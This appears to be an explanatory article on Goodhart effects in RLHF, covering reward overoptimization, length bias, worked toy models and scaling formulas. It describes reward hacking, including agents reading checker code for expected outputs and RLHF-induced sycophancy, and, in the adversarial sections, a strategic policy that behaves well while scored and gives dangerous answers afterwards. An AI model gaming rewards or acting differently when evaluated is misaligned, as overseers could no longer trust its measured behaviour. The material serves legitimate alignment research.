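# Adversarial, extremal and regressional Goodhart effects in reward optimization

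## Proxy rewards and the four Goodhart effects

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is seldom what the designers care about. For example, they may want helpful answers but cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they train on a proxy reward (U) and hope that it rises and falls with the true value (V). Quite often the trained system achieves a high U but a disappointing V. The usual name for this kind of failure is Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that covers several mechanisms.

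### Training against a learned reward

A language model is trained as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. They then show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they train the policy to score well on the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

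The reward model assigns one number to each response. Researchers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator picks response A over response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Since the formula uses only differences between scores, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and the error X = U − V is meaningful only once U and V are on a common scale.

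Two common ways of optimizing against such a score are policy-gradient training and best-of-n sampling. Policy-gradient training repeatedly draws responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the network's parameters to make the better-scoring responses more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits the size of each step. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest U, without changing the network.

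Either way the distribution of responses moves, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the optimized policy's responses. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Policy-gradient training can move the distribution much further, so developers commonly maximize the average of U minus a penalty of τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, according to Liu and colleagues, the policy may drift away from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses of the reward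 model.

### A reward model that overrates length

Answer length is a good running example because it is simple and common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking (raising U in ways that do not serve V).

Length bias can start in the comparisons used to train a reward model. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, examines training data in which the longer response wins in around 60% of pairs, so a model can predict the winner better than chance from length alone. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long-form answers, and found a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and length. When they rebalanced the data so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation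 disappeared and accuracy on unseen comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length.

They then trained a policy against the original reward model with PPO. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. U also rose, but when they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained. On their two other datasets, 27% and 53% remained. In another run, they replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a longer target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

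Newer models show the same growth in response length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training the open model Qwen3-8B with a standard policy-gradient method doubled its average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward rescaled to discourage length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average at 1,178 tokens, so better answers did not require the extra length. The bias can also favour concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was the concise one, while the older model did far better when it was the wordy one.

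### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity found in past statistics is likely to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains why this happens. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separated four mechanisms and illustrated each with an example about height and basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

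#### Regressional

Noise alone is enough to cause the regressional effect. Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is a normally distributed error independent of V. A response with a high U probably has a high V, but it probably also has a high X, so U probably overestimates V. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.

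If V is normal as well, the size of the shortfall follows exactly. Gao and colleagues derive it, in the present notation, as

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

When the true value V and the noise X have equal variance, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point above average in true value, and the other point comes from noise.

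Suppose that an extra paragraph improves an answer on average, though not every time, and that the reward model credits every paragraph with the average improvement. Optimization will then select some long, empty answers. On average, the selected answers will be worse than their scores indicate but still better than the shorter ones. Garrabrant advises still choosing the highest U in this case, and looking for a less noisy proxy. To get an unbiased estimate of V as well, one can discount U by the formula or measure again with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first's, such as a held-out test set. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards typical values, but they add that such estimates often require too much computation and are trustworthy only if the prior assumptions fit the world.

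#### Extremal

People establish that U tracks V by looking at ordinary cases, so the relation may fail at very high values of U. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A trend relating height to basketball ability, fitted to normal players, would not have predicted how badly he would have played.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification whose error was small over the observed data but grows when selection moves beyond them. For example, a straight line may fit the gentle part of a curve well but fail where the curve bends. In a change of regime, the process itself differs beyond some threshold a, so that U − V equals one constant below a and another above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds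 the range it was designed for.

Gao and colleagues apply the idea to answer length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model will keep giving higher scores to longer answers no matter how long they get, even at lengths that no annotator compared and where more words stop helping. They mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers when people would have wanted a short one.

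The remedy is to optimize less hard or stay close to familiar behavior. A KL penalty can do this. When Singhal and colleagues tripled theirs on WebGPT, the average answer was 120 tokens long instead of 230, but U was also lower and the judges' verdicts were less favorable. Quantilization, another method, limits the expected overestimate. It starts with a trusted distribution over actions whose average error is at most c, keeps only the top fraction f ranked by U, and chooses at random from those. Even if all the overestimation is in that top fraction, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, so keeping the top 1% gives a bound of 100c. Demski and Garrabrant like this guarantee but point out that nobody has said how to choose the trusted distribution or determine c.

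#### Causal

A correlation between the proxy U and the goal V may not hold after an intervention on U. Good basketball players tend to be tall, but a person whose goal is height will not grow taller by improving the proxy, basketball skill. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a common cause of U and V, on an intermediate step between them, and on U directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. One can avoid the effect by learning how U and V are causally related before intervening, or by selecting among cases that arise on their own, since selection alone does not produce it.

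In the long-answer example, informativeness might cause both length and quality. Padding an answer would then make it longer without making it more informative. Gao and colleagues discuss this case and expect causal Goodhart to behave much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, because padding that neither helps nor harms adds to X and leaves V unchanged, just as noise does. The two effects would be hard to distinguish on a plot of V against U, which is the main reason the causal effect gets little attention below.

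The length experiments do not fit the causal account very well. If that account were right, picking the longest of several natural answers should help, while training for length should not. Singhal and colleagues tested both. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples won 48% of comparisons with the starting policy, and the policy trained on length alone won 56%. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 52% and 64%. They suspect that training for length helped because the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so extra length has to come from more descriptive text. Without the penalty, training for length did little better than chance on both datasets. The judges were language models, which may favor longer answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

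#### Adversarial

The remaining effect requires a second agent with its own goal, W. If that agent knows that people select by U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W, and then high U no longer coincides with high V. For example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this. The designer selects for U = V + X, and the agent, having seen this, selects for W · X. If X has mean zero, W and W · X are uncorrelated across all possible states. But X is mostly positive among the states that survive the designer's selection, so a high W · X tends to go with a high W there, and the designer's selection has helped the agent. They also include "cobra effects" in the adversarial category, after the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In these cases the designer supplies the incentive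 to raise U, as in reinforcement learning, so it is disputed whether an ordinary policy under training counts as an adversary. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category is too broad to be of much use.

With long answers, a clear case of adversarial Goodhart would be a policy that has some other aim, has worked out that its evaluators reward length, and pads its answers to stay in use. Garrabrant's own example is a system that does what people want for as long as it is too weak to take power. He offers few remedies. Keeping the proxy secret may work against people, but he does not expect it to work against a much more intelligent adversary. He also mentions using a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that an adversary has no room to interfere, but he explicitly declines to recommend this.

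### Why only the regressional effect is benign

Garrabrant calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four, and also the hardest to avoid. In the formula above, the expected V rises with u at a constant rate, so the response with the highest U is still the best choice. More optimization still increases V, but by less than it increases U.

This depends on how the noise is distributed. Demski and Garrabrant describe a V with variance 1 and a U that equals V plus or minus 10, with even odds. A response with U = 11 then almost certainly has a V of 1, and a response with U = −8 almost certainly has a V of 2. The response with the lower score is better, even though the error is pure noise. The frequency of very large errors also matters. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the theory, selecting on U stays useful while extreme values are more common in V than in the error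 X. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection at first gains nothing and eventually lowers V.

There is no such assurance for the extremal effect, even in tame cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each. One of these has V = 0.9 and U = 0.62, and the other has V = 0.6 and U = 0.48. The third output has probability 0.02, V = 0.4 and U = 0.64; in the running example it would be an enormous padded answer. Anyone who sampled a few dozen outputs would conclude that U ranks them well. Under best-of-n sampling, average V rises from 0.74 at n = 1 to 0.84 at n = 4, because the better common output is usually selected. Average V then falls to 0.73 at n = 20 and 0.47 at n = 100, because the rare output is selected whenever it appears, and by n = 100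 it appears in most batches. Average U rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.64. Researchers use the term overoptimization for a decline in V under continued optimization of U. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models and take the extremal effect to be its main cause.

Demski and Garrabrant expect the four effects to appear in order as optimization increases, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, a developer may see only harmless noise in a small system and encounter the other effects after scaling up. Each of the four can produce long answers, so long answers alone don't show which effect is present. But the effects would have different consequences as systems grow. With noise alone, a larger system would be overrated but still improving. A breakdown at extreme scores would limit useful training, and it would matter whether larger reward models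 raise that limit faster than larger policies reach it. With an adversary, the behavior of weaker systems could be a poor guide to that of stronger ones. Which of these effects occur when a policy trains against a learned reward, and does the answer change as the systems grow?

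## When a policy optimizer counts as an adversary

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary reinforcement learning against a learned reward is adversarial. Some reserve the word for an agent that has its own goal and knows how people score it. Others apply it to any optimizer that exploits the gap between the proxy reward U and the true value V, which may include every RLHF run. The distinction affects which failures to expect, because a deliberate attacker will look for a reward model's worst flaw, however obscure, while a policy that training merely pushes towards higher scores may never encounter it.

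### An agent with a goal of its own

Garrabrant's adversary has its own goal W and knows that people select on U. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he adds that W and V are naturally opposed because they depend on the same resources, so the agent is a competitor rather than a careless helper.

A policy in ordinary RLHF training need not meet either condition. Training changes its parameters in whatever direction raises U, and this can happen without the policy having a separate goal or representing the reward model.

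A policy optimizer could still find an adversary without being one itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large, rich search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. Training is a search through possible networks, and a network that scores well may itself be an optimizer with its own objective, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective must have led to good scores in the cases that training checked, but it may lead to quite different results in other cases. They expect this failure to be hard to see early on, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and because adversaries produced by the system's own optimization appear only once that optimization is powerful enough.

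### Cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant define the adversarial category more broadly. It has two branches, both involving a regulator, who selects on U or sets incentives, and an agent, who responds.

In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goal and applies selection pressure knowing that the regulator will later select on U. The W · X model described earlier is an example. Adversarial misalignment is associated with Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

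In a cobra effect, the regulator changes the agent's goal from W₀ to W₀ + U by attaching an incentive to U. In the normal version, the agent then changes a cause of U that the regulator had overlooked or that had always been constant. The cobra breeders did this when they bred cobras instead of catching wild ones. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects for high values of its new goal, and this selection produces an extremal effect or worsens a regressional one.

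RLHF fits the non-causal version closely. Developers take a policy with existing tendencies and add an incentive to raise U. If they use a KL penalty, the training objective is roughly W₀ + U, since it rewards both closeness to the starting policy and high U. Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss RLHF, but by their definition it is a case of adversarial Goodhart, even when U differs from V only by noise.

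That makes the label "adversarial" less informative than it sounds. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the same training run counts as both regressional and adversarial, but only "regressional" helps predict that V will keep rising.

### An objection to the category

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises the related complaint that the other effects are defined statistically while the adversarial effect is defined in terms of agents, which makes it very hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or that they cover everything. Its author later accepted this mix of definitions as probably the best anyone can do, but still found "adversarial" extremely broad and proposed dividing it by how the designer got the incentives wrong.

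None of the following failures requires a hostile agent. One proposed division separates a reward whose highest point is in the wrong place from a reward that misleads the agent during learning. In an example of the second problem, the designer of a navigation agent had not penalized it for walking out of bounds, which ended the episode. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to obtain, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with zero. Another proposed division covers agents that corrupt the report of their own performance, like executives who inflate earnings statements to collect a bonus.

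Manheim agreed in the comments that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed further work. He pointed to a later paper in which he argues that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure mode, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

It seems most useful to read "regressional", "causal" and "extremal" in the taxonomy as describing how U and V diverge, and "adversarial" as describing why something exploits the gap. A case can therefore be both extremal and adversarial. Garrabrant notes that an adversary may take advantage of extremal Goodhart, since it is easier to manipulate the few situations with extreme values of U than to manipulate all of them. A policy with no aims can end up in the same situations just by optimizing U.

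### Manipulation, exploitation and incentives

Gao and colleagues, who measured overoptimization with a simulated human, define adversarial Goodhart narrowly, as occurring when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". They did not expect to see it because they thought their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and they warn that the trends they measured may break down once models are strong enough. They do not say exactly what makes manipulation active, but they treat very long answers as an extremal failure, so writing something that the reward model overrates evidently does not count as active manipulation by itself.

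In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) count as an adversary any optimizer that "actively exploits the gap" between the proxy and the true objective. In one of their examples, some agents attempting command-line tasks read the source code of the program that would check their work and extracted the expected outputs. In the other, RLHF has made a model so agreeable that it goes along with ambiguous requests when it should push back. There, they write, "the training signal itself acts as the adversary".

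These two examples have little in common. An agent that reads the checker's code acts on information about how it will be scored. An agreeable model may have no such information; training made agreeable answers more frequent because they received high scores. Belenky and colleagues also classify hollow implementations, which pass the checker without doing the intended work, as extremal, and loopholes in a task's stated constraints as causal. But an agent that uses a loophole also exploits the gap. Their definition of adversarial, read literally, would cover most of their other examples.

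A different argument starts from incentives. In RLHF, the policy's reward is the reward model's output, so exploiting the reward model is part of the training objective, even if the "adversary" is only gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Imitation learning gives a policy much less reason to exploit anything, because its objective is to match demonstrations. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) similarly argues that a network that maximizes a learned utility function has an incentive to find and exploit any errors in it. The paper compares these errors to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

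Treating a policy optimizer as an adversary sets a demanding standard for reward models. Much of the research on adversarial examples allows the attacker only small changes to an input. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) drops this restriction because an optimizer's attacks may be unforeseen and plainly visible, and it proposes that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize. That may well be right, but an ordinary policy optimizer doesn't require full robustness, because even a terrible flaw in the reward model does no harm in training if the policy never produces a response that triggers it.

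Neutral accounts of the same process often sound adversarial too. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, proposes that even "neutrally optimizing" U "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". Liu and colleagues want reward models to be reliable in the regions that optimization "will actively seek out", although they treat reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes overoptimization to "optimization amplification", which pushes the policy towards differences in behavior that the evaluator cannot detect. None of these accounts requires an agent that prefers errors. Since U = V + X, anything that raises U must raise V or X, and training produces whichever increase is easier to obtain.

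### Four kinds of search

It helps to separate four things that people may have in mind when they call something an adversary of a reward model.

- An ordinary policy receives U as its reward and nothing else. Training makes its high-scoring responses more probable, starting from the responses it already produces.
- A worst-case search looks for the response with the largest error X. How often the starting policy would produce that response makes no difference.
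- A trained attacker is a policy whose reward is the error itself. It learns by trial, as an ordinary policy does, but with a different target.
- A strategic policy represents how people score it and acts on that knowledge. If it also has a goal that conflicts with V, it satisfies Garrabrant's definition.

Researchers build worst-case searches and trained attackers mostly to test a network. Neither can calculate X directly, since that would require knowing V. Researchers usually get around this by taking a response they know is bad and looking for ways to raise its score while keeping V low.

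*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning, first with perturbations that need no access to the model, then with gradient-based attacks that use its internals, and finally with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each test exposed different weaknesses. In the reinforcement-learning test, policies reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and a measurable part of the gain in reward came from stylistic shortcuts. These policies exploited errors in the reward models without being rewarded for finding them, and the researchers could not have identified which errors from the results of the gradient-based attacks.

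### A policy with four possible responses

An ordinary policy can overoptimize and still miss the reward model's largest error. Suppose a policy can give one of four responses to a prompt. Response A is a short, adequate answer. B is fuller and better. C is a very long, padded answer that the reward model scores very highly. D contains dangerous advice, and the reward model scores it slightly above A.

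| Response | Starting probability | U | V | X = U − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.0999 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 5 | −3 | 8 |
| D | one in a billion | 1 | −20 | 21 |

Anyone who sampled a hundred responses from this policy would almost certainly see only A and B, and would conclude that U equals V.

Now suppose that developers train this policy with the KL penalty described earlier. Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of response y and π(y) for its probability after training. The objective is

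J(π) = Σ π(y) U(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

Its maximum has a simple form, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* also uses:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/τ).

This follows from writing the objective as J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(U/τ) and then rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty and more optimization.

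V does not appear in the formula, so the trained policy would be the same even if C were a superb answer with V = 5.

The following table gives the optimum for several values of τ. It leaves out D, whose probability is negligible throughout.

| τ | KL (nats) | A | B | C | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 54.5% | 44.7% | 0.9% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
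| 0.67 | 1.26 | 29.2% | 65.0% | 5.9% | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 10.5% | 63.7% | 25.7% | 2.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 9.13 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 4.98 | −2.97 |

At first, optimization mostly replaces A with B, and the policy improves. B starts out about a thousand times more common than C, so C's higher score makes little difference. But the ratio of C's probability to B's contains the factor e^(3/τ), so it grows as τ falls, and C becomes more likely than B once τ is below about 0.43. Average V peaks near τ = 0.67 and then collapses, while average U keeps rising.

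This is overoptimization without an adversary. The policy has no goal apart from its reward, has no information about how the reward model works, and is not rewarded specifically for finding errors. The reward model's flaw was there from the start, at a score the starting policy rarely reached, so the effect is extremal in the taxonomy's terms.

#### Best-of-n sampling on the same responses

Best-of-n sampling shows the same rise and fall. A batch of 100 responses has about a 1% chance of containing C, and a batch of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Average V peaks at 1.97 around n = 57, is still 1.95 at n = 100, and falls to −1.16 at n = 10,000.

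The best result from best-of-n is well above the 1.12 that the KL-penalized policy reaches, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. C wins whenever it is sampled, but its three-point lead over B gives it no further advantage. In the KL-penalized policy, the size of that lead strongly affects how often C is chosen.

Best-of-n sampling can also reach a flaw sooner than a KL-penalized policy. In the earlier three-output example, the rare bad output outscored the best common one by only 0.02. Best-of-100 selected it most of the time, but a KL-penalized policy would not favor it over the best common output until τ fell to about 0.006. So two ordinary optimizers can differ in how soon they reach a given flaw without either being more adversarial.

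#### Attackers and the rarest response

D has by far the largest error, but ordinary optimization almost never selects it. Its probability under the KL-penalized optimum rises slightly while average U is below 1, peaks at about 1.6 in a billion, and then declines. Under best-of-n, its probability stays below four in a billion for every n. D's score of 1 is lower than B's score of 2, and neither method takes into account how bad D really is.

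A worst-case search for the largest X returns D immediately because it doesn't depend on starting probabilities. An attacker trained from the same policy with the same KL penalty, but with X as its reward instead of U, also finds D. At τ = 1, where the ordinary policy has an average V of 0.87, the attacker's optimum puts about half its probability on D and has an average V of −10.3. At τ = 0.5, it almost always produces D. Because the weights grow exponentially with reward, a large enough reward can make a response likely even if its starting probability is one in a billion.

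These are optima, and a real training run may not reach them. Policy-gradient training normally has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. After 10,000 draws from the starting policy, there is still a 37% chance that C has not appeared, and D would take roughly a billion draws. Serious attacks on a network therefore use gradients or start from a response that is already bad, rather than relying only on lucky samples.

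However, real policies generalize from one response to another. If B scores better than A partly because it is longer, training on those two responses may teach the policy to write at length, which would make C more likely before it has ever been sampled. The starting distribution does provide protection, but an estimate based only on the number of samples may overstate how long it lasts.

A strategic policy could instead produce D because it wants what D would bring about. If it can also tell when its answers are being scored, it might give B throughout training and D afterwards. Its average V in training would be close to 2, better than anything in the table, and no measurement from that period would reveal a problem. In the other cases, more optimization makes the damage visible to anyone who can measure V.

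A rise and fall in V is therefore not evidence of an adversary. Better evidence would be a policy that reaches errors far too rare for its training to have rewarded, or one that behaves differently when someone is scoring it.

### Predictions

The accounts also differ about what developers should expect when they change something. The table at the end of this section compares the predictions. "Stated" means the named source makes the prediction or recommends the remedy. "Inferred" means the prediction follows from the definitions above or from the four-response example, so it deserves less weight.

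A larger reward model should make fewer errors on ordinary responses, but it is less certain to withstand a deliberate attack. *Safetywashing* (2024) studied whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. It found that robustness to older kinds of attack and to naturally difficult inputs correlates strongly with capability, but robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) and to gradient-based attacks does not. If the same holds for reward models, scaling them up would help much more against an ordinary policy than against an attacker.

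Gao and colleagues thought that V might peak after less movement from the starting policy if the policy was larger, but their comparison did not show this. In the four-response example, a larger policy might make C even rarer if it starts with a better distribution, or reach C sooner if it learns faster from each sample.

A KL penalty helps if harmful responses are rare under the starting policy. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget. The penalty also offers little protection if the starting policy is already strategic, because the harmful behavior is then close to that policy.

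New labels correct the reward errors that the policy has already reached. If annotators see C and mark it down, an ordinary policy settles on B, and further optimization brings average V close to 2. D remains as overrated as before, but this matters only if something searches for it, and a trained attacker would do so and switch to D.

Strategic and ordinary policies differ most sharply in how hiding the proxy affects them. An ordinary policy learns from scores, not from a description of the reward model, so hiding the proxy changes nothing as long as training supplies those scores. A strategic policy uses information about how it is scored, so withholding that information may at least slow it down.

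| Change | Noise (regressional) | Extreme regions (extremal) | Worst-case search or trained attacker | Strategic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More optimization | V keeps rising, but by less than U. Stated: Gao and colleagues | V rises and then falls. Stated: Gao and colleagues | Larger errors, including very rare ones. Inferred | Little sign of trouble at first. Stated: Demski and Garrabrant |
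| Larger reward model | Smaller shortfall, if the noise shrinks. Inferred | V falls more slowly. Stated: Gao and colleagues | Fewer errors, but the worst may remain. Inferred | Little help if the policy can still tell when it is being scored. Inferred |
| Larger policy | No larger shortfall at a given U. Inferred | V may peak after less movement from the start. Stated: Gao and colleagues | Faster discovery of flaws. Inferred | Manipulation becomes possible, and earlier trends may fail. Stated: Gao and colleagues |
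| Stronger KL penalty | Smaller gains in both U and V. Inferred | Less overoptimization. Stated: *Goodhart Taxonomy* | No effect on worst-case search; a handicap for a trained attacker. Inferred | Little help if the starting policy is already strategic. Inferred |
| Fresh labels | No effect on this part of the shortfall. Stated: Gao and colleagues | Higher V for the same total movement. Stated: Gao and colleagues | Repairs known flaws; the search moves to others. Inferred | Helps only where annotators see and recognize the bad behavior. Inferred |
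| Hidden proxy | No effect. Inferred | No effect while training still uses the scores. Inferred | Slows attacks that need access to the reward model. Inferred | May work against weaker agents, but probably not against a superintelligent one. Stated: *Goodhart Taxonomy* |

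## A simulated-human experiment that measured overoptimization

To find out whether more optimization lowers V, researchers have to measure V many times during optimization. This is expensive with human judges, because small differences in V take many labels to detect. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their policies were GPT-3-generation models, far weaker than current ones, but researchers still use the experiment's design and the two formulas it produced.

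### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues called it the "gold" reward model and defined V as its score. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, kept 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies were all smaller than the gold model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

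They then optimized the policy against a proxy's score, U, with either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded V throughout. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of runs. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled V to have a variance of 1.

Results on single questions are erratic. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n chose "A sponge" at n = 10 (U = 0.23, V = 0.48), an answer about a tornado at n = 100 (U = 0.90, V = −0.34), and one about a pothole at n = 30,000 (U = 0.95, V = 0.55). V is also only a network's estimate of what people want, and here the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

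### Two formulas for the rise and fall of V

Averaged over many questions, V rose and then fell while U went on rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. After trying various formulas, they settled on

V(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

V(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

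The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. In both formulas, α scales the part of the gain that grows in proportion to distance, and β determines how quickly further distance stops increasing the gain.

V peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd. Best-of-n loses its whole gain by twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning by about 2.7 times its peak distance.

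Suppose that α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n. V then peaks at d = 2.5 with a value of 1. A better reward model that halved β would double both numbers, moving the peak to d = 5 with a value of 2. But reaching the new peak would take about 200 billion samples per question (25 nats), up from about 1,400 (6.25 nats).

In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. For example, if α/β is 3, the peak is at about 55 nats. Cutting β by 10% moves it to about 106 nats and raises V there by 26%. Small errors in the fitted coefficients therefore greatly change any forecast of when to stop training.

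Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results accurately. The extrapolation is smaller than the sample counts suggest, since sixty times as many samples increase d, the square root of the KL divergence, by only about 30%.

There is less reason to trust the exact form of the reinforcement-learning formula. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Using a power of d instead also fixes it but adds a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for U, which grew roughly linearly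 with d, but not closely enough for a straight line to extrapolate well.

### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy and the data fixed, larger reward models made V peak later and higher. For best-of-n, α and β both changed roughly logarithmically with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the data barely helped. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing would give 0.693), while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need much less data to pass the threshold, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to this set-up.

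Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and data, and they found weak evidence for this. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more systematically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. More accurate proxies generally led to better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. A validation score is therefore useful for choosing a reward model but much less useful for judging how far one can safely optimize against it.

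### Why independent noise cannot make V fall

The formula for regressional Goodhart given earlier has a short derivation. Let U = V + X, where V and X are independent and normal, and let

b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V and U is just Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). The quantity V − bU therefore has a covariance with U of Var(V) − b · Var(U), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the average of V − bU is the same at every value of U. Rearranging gives

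E[V | U = u] = E[V] + b(u − E[U]).

The slope b lies between 0 and 1. Any method that only selects responses by U, as best-of-n does, raises average V by exactly b times as much as it raises average U, so it cannot lower average V.

The conclusion can hold even when the error is not perfectly normal. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same line holds if V is normal and the error is small and bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalizes the result, showing that average V grows without bound as selection for U increases, provided that V has no upper limit and the error is independent of V and rarely takes extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak Goodhart effect for normally distributed errors, though heavy-tailed errors can produce a strong one.

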